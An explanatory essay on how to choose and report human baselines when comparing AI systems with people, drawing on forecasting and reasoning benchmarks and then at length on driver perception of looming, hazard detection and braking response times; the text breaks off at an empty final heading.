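# Choosing the human baseline when comparing AI with human performance

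## What a human baseline is and what it consists of

A human baseline is the measured or modelled human performance with which researchers compare an AI system's performance. A score of 10% on a hard test could be poor or strong, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government evaluators, recommends comparison with human performance as one way to tell. Because people differ, and so do the ways of measuring them, the same AI score can be above one human baseline and below another.

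One example is ForecastBench, a public test in which AI models and people estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That was better than the median forecast of a group from the general public but worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate prediction.

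GPT-4.5 was superhuman relative to the public's median forecast and subhuman relative to the superforecasters'. Both words mean only "better" or "worse" than a stated human baseline, so a claim that omits the baseline is incomplete. However, for half of the questions, GPT-4.5 received the current forecast from a prediction market or forecasting site and mostly copied it (the correlation was 0.994), so part of its score reflected human judgement.

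The gap to the superforecasters has since narrowed, and by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so comparing them with the AI systems requires extrapolating across different questions.

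### The six parts

A human baseline consists of the people measured, how researchers selected them, the task, the conditions, the score, and the rule for combining individual results into one figure. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports all six for its two human groups.

| Part | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 adults | 39 forecasters |
| Selection | Volunteers from Prolific, a paid-survey site, and from Facebook advertisements | Strong record on geopolitical questions |
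| Task | 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200 | 20 from the same set, with the option of more |
| Conditions | One-hour survey | Nine days, with discussion from about halfway |
| Score | Brier score | Brier score |
| Combining rule | Median forecast on each question, from 49 answers on average | Median forecast on each question, from 8 answers on average |
| Result | 0.121 | 0.096 |

The superforecasters had nine days, while the public had an hour, and they could read one another's forecasts and reasons. The gap between 0.121 and 0.096 therefore reflects time and discussion as well as skill, and these figures don't show how the public would have done with nine days and a chance to confer. The baseline also depends on the scoring method. After a change in method, the superforecasters' score went from 0.096 to 0.081, which is the figure Bastani and colleagues compared with GPT-4.5's.

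The rule for combining individual forecasts is easy to overlook, but it can change the baseline considerably. Karger and colleagues scored the median forecast on each question, rather than scoring each person and reporting the median score. Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. Each person gives 90% to two events and 10% to the third, with a different event getting the 10% each time. Each person's Brier score is about 0.28 (lower is better), but the median forecast is 90% on every event, which scores 0.01. A model that beats "the public" on ForecastBench has therefore beaten the crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecasts.

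Many published reports of human baselines omit some of the six parts. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined well-known claims that machines had overtaken people on language and image tests. They found reports that omitted the number of participants, the recruitment method or the variation between people. One claim about image classification was based on a single human annotator.

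A small sample of participants can make a human baseline unreliable even when the report states its size. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its website at one point stated that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. That lead was about four questions on a test of just over 200. The SimpleBench team has since struck out the claim.

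The selection of participants determines the baseline population, meaning the people a baseline represents. For claims about people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This probably sets a higher bar than a sample of all adults would. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same AI model writing the code for all of them, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. This baseline describes a composite expert, since different people can supply the best attempt on different tasks.

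An average would have been a lower baseline, sometimes much lower. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Aden Barton (2026) reported a study by Mercor, a company that sells expert evaluation of AI, on tasks adapted from its own accounting benchmark. Twelve junior accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. GPT-5 scored about 69%, far above the average but well below the best accountant. Newer models score at or near 100%, so they beat the human baseline whether it is the average or the best score.

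A comparison also needs a rule for combining the machines' results, because different rules can lead to different conclusions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters, working as a team, finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, a statistical tie. Against a team of all 274 programs, the professionals led by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals placed above every program.

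Reporting standards have begun to cover details of the human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should disclose likely bias in recruitment and important differences between the tests given to humans and to the model. They should also briefly justify using a human figure that is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

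### What three numbers can support

An invented example helps separate the claims a baseline supports from similar-sounding claims it does not support. On a test marked out of 100, an AI system scores 75, a large sample of ordinary adults averages 60, and a large sample of specialists averages 85. The system and both groups answer the same questions under the same conditions.

On this test and under these conditions, the AI scored 15 points above the average adult and 10 points below the average specialist. Whether it counts as superhuman or subhuman therefore depends on which average is the baseline.

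Suppose a researcher recruits "humans" without separating the two groups. If half of the recruits are specialists, the baseline is 72.5 and the AI is ahead. If 60% are specialists, the baseline is 75, which matches the AI's score. Above 60%, the AI falls behind, even though its performance and that of each person are unchanged.

Several tempting claims do not follow from the three numbers:

- *The AI beats most adults.* Ten adults, six scoring 80 and four scoring 30, average 60. Six of the ten beat the AI.
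- *Any specialist beats the AI.* Three specialists at 95 and one at 55 average 85, and the AI beats the last of them.
- *The AI is 25% better than an ordinary adult.* It is true that 75 is 1.25 times 60. But if the questions are true-or-false, guessing alone earns about 50. Counted from there, the adult has 10 points and the AI has 25, which is two and a half times as many.
- *The AI has come 60% of the way from layperson to specialist.* That holds for points (15 out of 25). Whether it holds for skill depends on how hard the remaining 10 points are to earn.
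- *The AI can do an ordinary adult's work but not a specialist's.* The test may cover a small part of either job, or leave out the part where mistakes are expensive.

The numbers also contain nothing about the best specialist, or about specialists working together.

Supporting a claim about "most people" requires the full distribution of human scores. Burnell and colleagues suggested reporting the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms. A score above the median means the system matches at least half of the sample, and a score at the 99th percentile means it matches almost everyone in it. Beating the highest score in the sample is a somewhat stronger test, but they noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify and that even a good sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

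### Ceilings, standards, control groups and human-likeness

A baseline is different from a ceiling, the highest score that a test allows, though people often confuse the two. In the invented example the ceiling is 100, so a system that matched the average specialist would still have 15 points to gain. On ForecastBench the ceiling is a Brier score of 0, while answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. Bastani and colleagues calculated that superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that uninformed answer and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. Some of the remaining third is presumably unattainable because some events are close to chance, but nothing suggests that the result of 39 people is the exact limit. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the superforecaster median a "human reference point" and expects that AI systems may exceed it. Claude Opus 5 has already reached the ceiling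 on Mercor's accounting tasks, scoring 100% on all 20 of its attempts, so those tasks can no longer measure how far its ability extends.

A legal or safety standard sets out what a person or machine ought to achieve, whereas a baseline records what people do achieve. If a licensing body set a pass mark of 80 for the invented test, the AI would fail despite outscoring the average adult. If the pass mark were 70, it would pass despite scoring below the average specialist. Standards and baselines are easy to confuse when a rule describes its standard in human terms. Several driving rules refer to a careful and competent driver, meaning an attentive and skilled human rather than the average one. Measurements of real drivers can inform such a standard, but they can't determine how much care it should require.

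Control groups are used in studies of whether AI helps people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats these "human uplift studies" separately from automated tests of a model. They compare people who have the AI with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. A human baseline is instead compared with the AI working alone. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the AI scores 75 alone, while specialists average 85 without it and 90 with it. The AI is subhuman relative to the specialist average but still useful to specialists, perhaps because it catches errors that they tend to miss. Suppose also that ordinary adults rise only from 60 to 70 with the AI's help, which is below the AI's own score, because they overrule some of its correct answers.

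A test of human-likeness measures whether a machine behaves as people do, mistakes included. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguished "human-level" performance, which matches or exceeds people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which shows similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers. An AI that matched the average specialist's score of 85 but failed questions every specialist finds easy would be human-level relative to that average but not human-like.

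The distinction matters in practice for questions about humour, morals or social life. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests on these subjects, and on average the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. A machine with a perfect score would therefore resemble the participants less than one that departed from the official answers on about three questions in ten, provided that it did so on the same questions as they did. In theorem proving, by contrast, imitating human errors would be pointless or harmful.

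### Why driving is the central case

Few activities offer as much material on human baselines as driving. Researchers have measured the limits of drivers' perception, including how well people judge the approach of another vehicle. Field data cover billions of miles on real roads, whereas the human data in most AI tests come from only a few hours of work by recruited participants. Regulators have also written human baselines into the rules for automated driving systems, which drive without a human driver under set conditions. Choosing all drivers or only sober ones as the baseline population can therefore affect whether a company may put its vehicles on the road, while a similar choice in a language test might get only a footnote.

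Driving also shows how much the definition of the task matters. Cowley and colleagues contrasted an algorithm trained to recognise pedestrians with a driver looking out for them. The algorithm does not tire, however many images it processes. The driver can read street signs and anticipate where people are likely to appear, but may be distracted when someone steps out. A test on still photographs removes both the driver's foresight and the distraction, so its result may not hold on the street. Even an alert, experienced driver is limited by what the eye can register in the time available.

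## What drivers can and cannot judge by eye

A driver approaching a stopped car has to judge how soon they will reach it without directly measuring the distance or closing speed. Much of the useful information comes from looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as it gets closer. Looming is faint at long range and becomes obvious late, which limits how early a driver can recognise an emergency. Researchers disagree about where that limit lies, and the limit chosen can shift a human baseline for collision avoidance by seconds.

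### How looming gives the time to collision

An object's visual angle is the angle between the lines of sight to its left and right edges. For an object of width W at distance D, the angle is about W/D radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). A car 1.8 m wide and 100 m away has a visual angle of 1.8/100 = 0.018 radians, or about one degree.

Suppose a driver is closing at speed v on a car of width W that is a distance D ahead. After a short time t, the distance is D − vt and the visual angle is about W/(D − vt). Subtracting the original angle, W/D, and dividing by t gives a growth rate of Wv/(D(D − vt)), which approaches Wv/D² as t shrinks to zero. At 100 m and 30 m/s (108 km/h), the image of a car 1.8 m wide grows at 1.8 × 30/100² = 0.0054 radians per second. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues,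 2021) gives the exact formula, which has D² + W²/4 in place of D². For a car 20 m away, the two formulas differ by about 0.2%.

Because the formula squares the distance, halving the distance quadruples the growth rate. For a stopped car 1.8 m wide and a driver travelling at a steady 30 m/s, the figures are:

| Distance | Time to collision | Visual angle (radians) | Growth rate (radians per second) |
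|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 10 s | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 200 m | 6.7 s | 0.009 | 0.0014 |
| 134 m | 4.5 s | 0.013 | 0.0030 |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 0.018 | 0.0054 |
| 50 m | 1.7 s | 0.036 | 0.0216 |

Between 300 m and 50 m the image becomes six times as wide, but its growth rate increases 36-fold.

Dividing the visual angle by its growth rate gives (W/D) ÷ (Wv/D²) = D/v, which is the time to collision. The width cancels out, and the calculation requires neither the distance nor the speed. At 100 m the ratio is 0.018/0.0054 = 3.3 seconds, the same as 100 m divided by 30 m/s. Researchers call this ratio tau. Marc Green, in *Rear End Collisions*, traces the idea to the astronomer Fred Hoyle's 1957 book *The Black Cloud* and credits D. N. Lee with recognising in 1976 that it mattered for driving.

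Tau gives the correct time to collision only if the closing speed stays constant. If the car ahead is braking, the closing speed keeps rising and the collision comes sooner than tau indicates.

The growth rate alone is much less informative than the ratio. A car 60 m away with a closing speed of 10 m/s produces a growth rate of 0.005 radians per second, and so does the same car 120 m away with a closing speed of 40 m/s, but the first driver has six seconds before impact and the second has three. Looming also doesn't distinguish a stopped car from a slow one. Green points out that a driver at 60 mph approaching a vehicle at 20 mph sees the same looming as a driver at 40 mph approaching a stationary one.

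### The threshold of 0.003 radians per second

Researchers have usually assumed that people detect looming once the growth rate passes a fixed threshold, often put at about 0.003 radians per second. According to Markkula and colleagues, this assumption is also used in crash litigation to help decide whether an attentive driver should have been able to avoid the collision.

Setting Wv/D² equal to 0.003 and solving for the distance gives D = √(Wv/0.003). For the car in the table, this is √(54/0.003), or about 134 m. On the conventional view, a driver closing at 30 m/s can therefore first see the gap shrinking about 4.5 seconds before impact.

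Because detection distance grows only with the square root of speed, drivers have less time to react at high speed. At 15 m/s, the same driver would detect the looming at 95 m, 6.3 seconds before impact. Doubling the speed to 30 m/s lengthens the detection distance by only 41% but quadruples the braking distance.

In *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996) asked four groups of people to rate the closing speed between their own vehicle and one ahead. Participants had to express one speed as a ratio of another, and they could do so only when the image of the vehicle ahead was growing faster than about 0.003 radians per second. Engineering students found this easier than members of the public did and rated the speeds more accurately. The threshold therefore partly reflects how comfortable people are with ratios, and a baseline of engineering students would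 have looked more perceptive than the public.

Rating a closing speed is also harder than noticing that a gap is closing. Green argues that drivers can tell whether they are gaining on a vehicle from cues such as the changing distance between them, even when they cannot tell how fast. *Perceptual Thresholds in Car-Following* reviewed experiments on this simpler ability and found most results fairly consistent with sensitivity to the relative speed divided by the spacing (v/D), which is the inverse of the time to collision. So 134 m is better understood as the point where a driver can start to judge the rate of closing than as the point where the driver first notices any change.

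Other estimates of the threshold are much higher. Green cites a 1984 figure of 0.0275 radians per second, which Plotkin derived from road accidents. Green considers 0.004 to 0.008 a reasonable range for ordinary drivers in good daylight. The next table applies these values to the same stopped car, assuming that the approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and travels 45 m in that time.

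| Assumed threshold (radians per second) | Distance at detection | Time to collision | Distance left when braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 134 m | 4.5 s | 89 m |
| 0.004 | 116 m | 3.9 s | 71 m |
| 0.008 | 82 m | 2.7 s | 37 m |
| 0.0275 | 44 m | 1.5 s | None |

According to Green, few drivers brake harder than 0.5 g (half the acceleration due to gravity), about two-thirds of what is normally achievable. Stopping from 30 m/s takes about 92 m at 0.5 g and 61 m at 0.75 g. With a threshold of 0.003, a driver who brakes at 0.5 g hits the car at about 5 m/s. With a threshold of 0.008, even a driver who brakes at 0.75 g hits it at about 19 m/s. An automated driving system that stopped just short of the car would do only slightly better than the first driver, but would avoid a potentially fatal crash that the second driver could not.

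In *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity*, Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) noted that laboratory, simulator and driving studies pointed to a threshold of about 0.003, while crash reconstructions suggested a value about ten times as large. They concluded that the lower value was the true psychological threshold.

Part of the disagreement arises because investigators may be able to work out from crash data when a driver braked, but not when the driver first perceived the danger. The same braking time fits an early perception followed by a slow response, or a late perception followed by a quick one. *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle* (Xue, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attempt by Maddox and Kiefer to estimate the threshold from real accidents. A range of combinations of threshold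 and reaction time fitted the data.

Drivers may also see looming and reasonably do nothing, because they constantly gain on other vehicles and there is usually no emergency. Green reports that in recordings of everyday driving, drivers did not reliably respond until the growth rate reached 0.02 radians per second, well above the laboratory threshold. In the stopped-car example, the driver would reach that rate 52 m away, 1.7 seconds before impact. A value based on when drivers brake is useful for predicting braking, but it would be a poor estimate of what they can see.

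### Evidence that builds up over time

The dispute over the right value assumes that there is a single value to find. Markkula and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it.

*Detection thresholds in car following situations and peripheral vision* (Lamble, Laakso and Summala, 1999) describes a test-track study that later researchers used as the basis for their own experiment. Participants followed a car at a distance of 20 m or 40 m. The lead car slowed gently, at 0.7 m/s², without showing its brake lights, and participants pressed the brake pedal as soon as they saw it getting closer. Those who started 40 m behind responded when the lead car's image was growing more slowly than it was for those who started 20 m behind. If drivers had a fixed threshold for detecting this growth, the rate would have been the same at both distances.

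Markkula and colleagues moved the task to a screen in a dark room. Participants rested their chins on a support and watched a photograph of the back of a car, sized to match a real one 20 m or 40 m away. After a random delay of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, the image began to grow as if the car were slowing at 0.35 or 0.7 m/s². The two distances and two decelerations made four looming conditions. Participants pressed a key when they saw the car coming closer. In one trial out of six the image never grew, as a check on guessing, and participants wrongly reported an approach in 6.1% of those trials. The final analysis covered 22 participants with an average of 182 trials each.

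The starting distance affected the results as it had on the test track, and so did the new, gentler deceleration. Average response times ranged from 1.1 seconds in the fastest looming condition to 2.4 seconds in the slowest. Putting those times into the looming formula gives growth rates of about 0.004 radians per second in the fastest condition and 0.001 in the slowest. People thus detected slow looming at about a third of the conventional threshold, but only after watching it for longer.

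Markkula and colleagues explained the pattern with an accumulator model, in which the brain adds up evidence over time and responds when the total is large enough. At each small step of time Δt, the model updates its total evidence E as follows:

new E = max(0, old E + K × growth rate × Δt + random noise)

The constant K sets how strongly looming counts as evidence, and the total evidence, E, cannot fall below zero. When E reaches 1, the model has detected the approach, and the key press follows after a short delay. A growth rate of 0.001 radians per second lasting three seconds contributes as much evidence as a rate of 0.003 lasting one second. Without the noise, adding up the growth rate over time gives the total increase in visual angle, so the model responds when the image has grown by a certain amount, however quickly or slowly.

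A fixed threshold could also produce responses at lower growth rates in the slow conditions if perception is noisy. A chance fluctuation can push a weak signal over the threshold, and slow looming allows more time for this to happen. Markkula and colleagues therefore fitted a noisy-threshold model, with as many adjustable parameters as the accumulator, to each participant's responses. It predicted responses that were much too late when looming was slow. The accumulator fitted better for 21 of the 22 participants, usually by a wide margin.

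Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp gave a more tentative result. In every condition, a signal associated with decisions began on average less than half a second before the key press, even though participants had been watching the image grow for 1 to 2.5 seconds. Markkula and colleagues suggested that one process in the brain gathers evidence of looming and a second chooses the response once the first has finished. If so, people may have little or no awareness of an approach while the evidence is building up. The experiment was not designed to test this idea.

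Growth rates at detection were only slightly lower in the laboratory than on the test track. Markkula and colleagues thought the difference might come from the laboratory's quieter surroundings and pressing a key with a finger instead of a pedal with a foot. The agreement is reassuring because one study used a photograph and the other a moving car.

But both studies tested a narrow range of conditions. The car started no more than 40 m away, and the closing speed was still below about 2 m/s when people responded. The driver in the stopped-car example is closing at 30 m/s from several times that distance. Green notes that no looming study has tested drivers at motorway speed who come upon a stopped or slow vehicle, and Markkula and colleagues called for tests in more varied, real-world conditions. They also suggested that memory for older evidence might fade when looming is very slow, though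 their data could be explained without this. The figure of 134 m could therefore be too long or too short.

Xue and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to ordinary driving. They had 46 people follow a car in a simulator without telling them that it would brake. The car braked at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² with its brake lights on. Accumulator models again matched the timing of the drivers' braking better than threshold models, and including the brake lights as evidence improved them further. They also worked better when looming was measured as the growth rate of the car's visual angle divided by the angle itself, which is one over tau, rather than as the growth rate alone.

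A fixed threshold for detecting looming is a problem in a human baseline because its error depends on the situation. Markkula and colleagues found that a threshold set at the average growth rate predicted detection too early when looming was fast and too late when it was slow, with errors of up to several seconds. A modelled driver with this threshold would be too good in some scenarios and too poor in others, so an automated system could look better or worse than a human depending on the mix of scenarios in the test.

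### Errors in distance, speed and time to collision

An image contains enough information to calculate the time to collision, but people may not use it. In *Image Velocity, Not Tau, Explains Arrival-Time Judgments From Global Optical Flow*, Kerzel, Hecht and Kim (1999) challenged earlier evidence that people use a version of tau to judge when an object will pass them. They argued that people relied on how fast the image moved. Green cites research in which a weighted combination of image size and growth rate predicted braking better than tau did. These simpler cues usually change along with the time to collision, so they are good enough for most driving, but they can mislead when an object is unusually small or approaches unusually fast.

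People can be quite precise when they only have to compare two approaches. Lee, Ales and Harris (2020), in *Three-Dimensional Motion Perception*, cite earlier laboratory work in which observers could distinguish looming speeds that differed by as little as 5%. That precision may not come from judging speed alone, because an object that approaches faster also covers more ground or takes less time. Their own experiments included trials in which the two speeds were identical but one approach lasted longer and covered more distance. Participants' answers suggested that they used a variety of cues and did not always rely on speed alone.

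Changes of speed during an approach proved harder to judge. Eleven participants watched pairs of one-second approaches and had to pick the one in which the speed changed. One approach stayed at 40 cm/s, while the other switched halfway from a slower speed to a faster one, in the most extreme case from 10 to 70 cm/s. The results were consistent with participants using other strategies rather than responding to the change itself. The display was a pair of lines about a metre from the eye, so the result may not carry over to traffic. If it does, drivers may see that a gap is closing but not that it is closing faster and faster.

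Hoffmann and Mortimer found that perceived closing speed rose roughly as the actual speed to the power of 0.8, so when the closing speed doubled, it felt about 1.7 times as fast. But a straight line fitted their data equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

Drivers overtaking on a two-lane road must judge oncoming cars at distances where looming is almost no help. Suppose a driver at 25 m/s needs ten seconds in the opposite lane, and an oncoming car 1.8 m wide is also travelling at 25 m/s. The two close at 50 m/s, so the oncoming car must be at least 500 m away when the manoeuvre begins. At that distance its image grows at 0.00036 radians per second, about an eighth of the conventional threshold of 0.003. The growth rate reaches that threshold only about three and a half seconds before the cars would meet. If the oncoming car is travelling at 35 m/s instead, its image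 at 500 m is the same size and grows at 0.00043 radians per second. The driver then has only 8.3 seconds for a ten-second manoeuvre, and little chance of seeing the difference. The driver has to assume that the oncoming car is travelling at a normal speed, which can be fatal if it is going faster.

A driver waiting to pull out at a junction faces a similar problem with small vehicles. Gould's *Perceptual Errors in Judging the Approach of Motor Vehicles* describes image size and growth rate as the most dependable cues to whether approaching traffic is an immediate threat, but notes that people judge the arrival time of smaller vehicles less accurately than that of larger ones. The looming formula suggests one reason. At 15 m/s, the image of a car 1.8 m wide is growing at 0.003 radians per second when the car is 95 m away, 6.3 seconds before it arrives. The image of a motorcycle 0.8 m wide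 doesn't reach that rate until the motorcycle is 63 m away, 4.2 seconds before it arrives.

Drivers rely on expectation to judge what they cannot see. Green describes a driver who hit a stopped tanker lorry at 60 to 65 mph. The lorry was plainly visible the whole time, but the driver could not see its speed. The driver recalled seeing it about 12 seconds before impact and assuming it was moving at normal speed, then noticing a problem at four to five seconds and recognising an emergency at three. Green calculated that the lorry's visual angle was growing at about 0.004 radians per second at 4.5 seconds and 0.0097 at three. This is one person's recollection after a crash, but it fits these calculations well.

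A driver who correctly estimates the time to collision must still judge whether the car can stop. Green argues that people tend to expect braking distance to rise in proportion to speed, when it actually rises with the square of speed. Someone whose hardest braking has been at 30 mph might expect to need twice the distance at 60 mph, but would actually need four times the distance. Drivers start braking with more time left before a collision at higher speeds, but according to Green, not enough to make up for the longer stopping distance.

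### What drivers take in at a glance

Looming describes one object that is already on a collision course. Drivers also have to notice that a scene contains a hazard, sometimes just after looking back at the road, and they can do so very quickly.

*Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues, 2020) measured how long people need to see a road scene before they can detect a hazard or choose how to avoid it. The 49 participants watched short dashcam clips, some of which contained an imminent hazard, such as a moose entering the road or an object falling off a truck. According to MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, a burst of visual noise appeared before and after each clip. Participants pressed a brake pedal if they had seen a hazard and an accelerator if they hadn't. In a second test, they turned a toy wheel left or right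 to show how they would avoid the hazard.

The first clip lasted 750 milliseconds. After a correct answer the next clip was shorter, and after a mistake it was longer, so the length settled near the minimum that each person needed. The averages differed considerably by age:

| Drivers | Viewing time to detect a hazard | Viewing time to choose an evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
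| Aged 55–69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

These times measure how much video people had to see. They leave out the time needed to finish thinking, look up from a phone, or move a foot or a wheel, so a driver could not stop or swerve within them. MIT News contrasts them with other studies, which found that attentive drivers need about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard after detecting it. A benchmark that gave a human driver 388 milliseconds to start steering after a hazard appeared would be using a viewing time as a response time.

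The age difference matters when the benchmark has to represent drivers in general. Older participants needed 217 milliseconds more viewing time than younger ones to choose an evasion, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6.5 m in that time. The participants in the looming experiment by Markkula and colleagues had an average age of 26.5, so its results may also overstate how well the driving population performs.

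Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people grasp a road scene as a whole, without searching it item by item. The earlier *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye* (Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues, 2017) found that understanding begins within about 100 milliseconds, though a look that short is not enough for safe driving. *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences* (Sanocki, Islam and colleagues, 2015) reported that observers failed to perceive pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, especially in crowded traffic scenes. An average detection time across all hazards can hide much worse performance on these road users, who are the most vulnerable.

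Drivers can predict some hazards before they fully develop. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, drivers clicked on the place in a video excerpt where they expected a hazard. Their choices converged most between 2 seconds and 0.5 seconds before the hazard began, which suggests that the useful clues appear in that interval. These clues, which can include another road user's apparent intentions, let people anticipate a hazard earlier than a calculation based on looming alone would predict.

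Drivers get much of this information through peripheral vision, which covers everything outside the small central area they aim at an object. *Did you look at the moose?* warns against treating where a driver is looking as a measure of awareness. Drivers can gather information about a hazard without looking straight at it, and can miss one that they are looking straight at.

Peripheral vision is less sensitive to an approaching car, however. *Modeling driver control behavior in both routine and near-accident driving* (Markkula, 2014) describes a study by Lamble and colleagues in which the further participants looked from the car ahead, the faster its image had to grow before they detected that the gap was closing. In a driving simulator, Svärd found that drivers seemed to collect evidence for braking while looking at another task. When that task was further from the road ahead, though, they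 often missed the threat during the task and braked later after looking back. A model driver that is blind during every glance away from the road would therefore be too pessimistic, although it would be too optimistic to assume equally good vision in all directions.

### Human baselines and perfect knowledge

Simulated drivers can easily have knowledge that real ones lack, because a simulation contains the exact position and speed of every vehicle. Suppose a modelled driver travelling at 30 m/s knows from 300 m away that a car is stationary, and starts braking at once. Braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², is enough to stop in time. A driver who first judges the closing speed from 134 m away and takes 1.5 seconds to respond must brake at about 5 m/s², slightly more than the 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) that few drivers ever exceed.

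An automated system that starts braking at 200 m would react later than the modelled driver but earlier than the second one. It would be a mistake to call the system subhuman because it reacted later than the modelled driver. A benchmark that assumes drivers know exact distances and speeds does not describe any human, even if its braking and response time are reasonable. A regulator that wants machines to brake that early can still use it as a safety standard, but it should not be presented as a measurement of people.

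Replacing perfect knowledge with a single looming threshold makes the modelled driver more human, but not by a dependable amount. The model also needs perception that varies with how the danger develops, and it needs brake lights and other clues that let people act before looming is strong. Participants in the threshold measurements who stare at one car in a dark room, waiting for it to look bigger, come close to the best that human vision can do in that task. A baseline built on their results therefore represents drivers who are already looking at the right vehicle and expect it to slow down.

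## Laboratory and field performance

The same person can perform differently in a test and at work. A participant in a braking experiment often knows that an emergency is coming and may have practised it several times that hour. A driver on the way home has no warning, may be tired, and may go years without an emergency. Mistakes also have no consequences in the experiment but can be fatal on the road. These differences can raise or lower a human baseline. Driver response time, the time from a defined starting event to the start of braking or steering, shows how large the effect can be.

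### Expected and unexpected events

In 2000 Marc Green reviewed the research on braking and proposed typical response times based on how much the driver expects the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) gives his figures as 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event such as brake lights coming on, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something suddenly entering the driver's path. At 30 m/s, a car travels at least 22 m further while the driver responds to a surprise than while the driver responds to a fully expected event.

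A test on a real road can still measure forewarned drivers. Johansson and Rumar, in *Driver's brake-reaction times*, stopped 321 drivers on the open road and told them they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. To find out how much the warning mattered, they also tested five drivers repeatedly, with and without a warning. Comparing each driver's own results removes the differences between individuals, although five people can't represent drivers in general.

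Practice has a similar effect to a warning, because repeated events soon stop being surprising. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reused data from four driving simulator studies, but only from the first emergency each driver met.

Summala, who worked on the test-track study of looming, objected that Green's figures neglected urgency. Drivers can respond to a highly unexpected event in a second or less if the danger is close enough. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports an average of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object, well below Green's 1.5. Engström and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments in which a vehicle ahead braked, where average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the vehicles when the braking began accounted for 88% of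 that variation, so much of it came from how the experiments were set up rather than from the drivers. Green has since acknowledged the problem of neglecting urgency.

### Braking in real emergencies

Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. Most came from SHRP 2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans.

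Many experiments start timing a driver's response when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on. That was seldom a useful starting point in these recordings. In 59% of the 264 events with suitable data, the lights were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in another 7% they never came on. In the remaining 34%, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after.

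Looming explained the timing much better. Markkula and colleagues measured it as one over tau, so a value of 0.2 per second corresponds to a time to collision of five seconds. In 142 events, looming had already reached this level when drivers looked back at the road. All but one braked within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. In the other 122 events, drivers were watching the road as looming passed this level. Of these drivers, 66% braked within the next second, 16% had already braked, and 18% took longer. Some of the slowest had good reason not to expect a stop, for example because the vehicle ahead had signalled to leave the motorway but then stopped in its lane.

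Markkula and colleagues concluded that a typical "reaction time" to a surprise mostly measures how quickly the danger develops. On this view, a driver who brakes three seconds after the brake lights come on may have reacted quickly, because the car ahead began to loom strongly only at the end of those three seconds.

The recordings don't show which measure of looming matters. A growth rate of 0.02 radians per second fitted almost as well as the value of 0.2 per second. In the stopped-car example, however, looming reaches the first level 1.7 seconds before impact and the second level five seconds before. A model that fits these recordings could therefore be wrong by more than three seconds in a high-speed approach.

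The sample also leaves out drivers who braked early enough to avoid even a near-crash, which could make people look slower than they are. Markkula and colleagues accepted that this may have affected their results, but doubted that it explained the main pattern. The omission could account for the shortage of early responses, but not for the way responses clustered just after looming reached 0.2 per second. Their model also explained 73% of the variation in average response time across four simulator studies, which had no such selection.

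### When the clock starts

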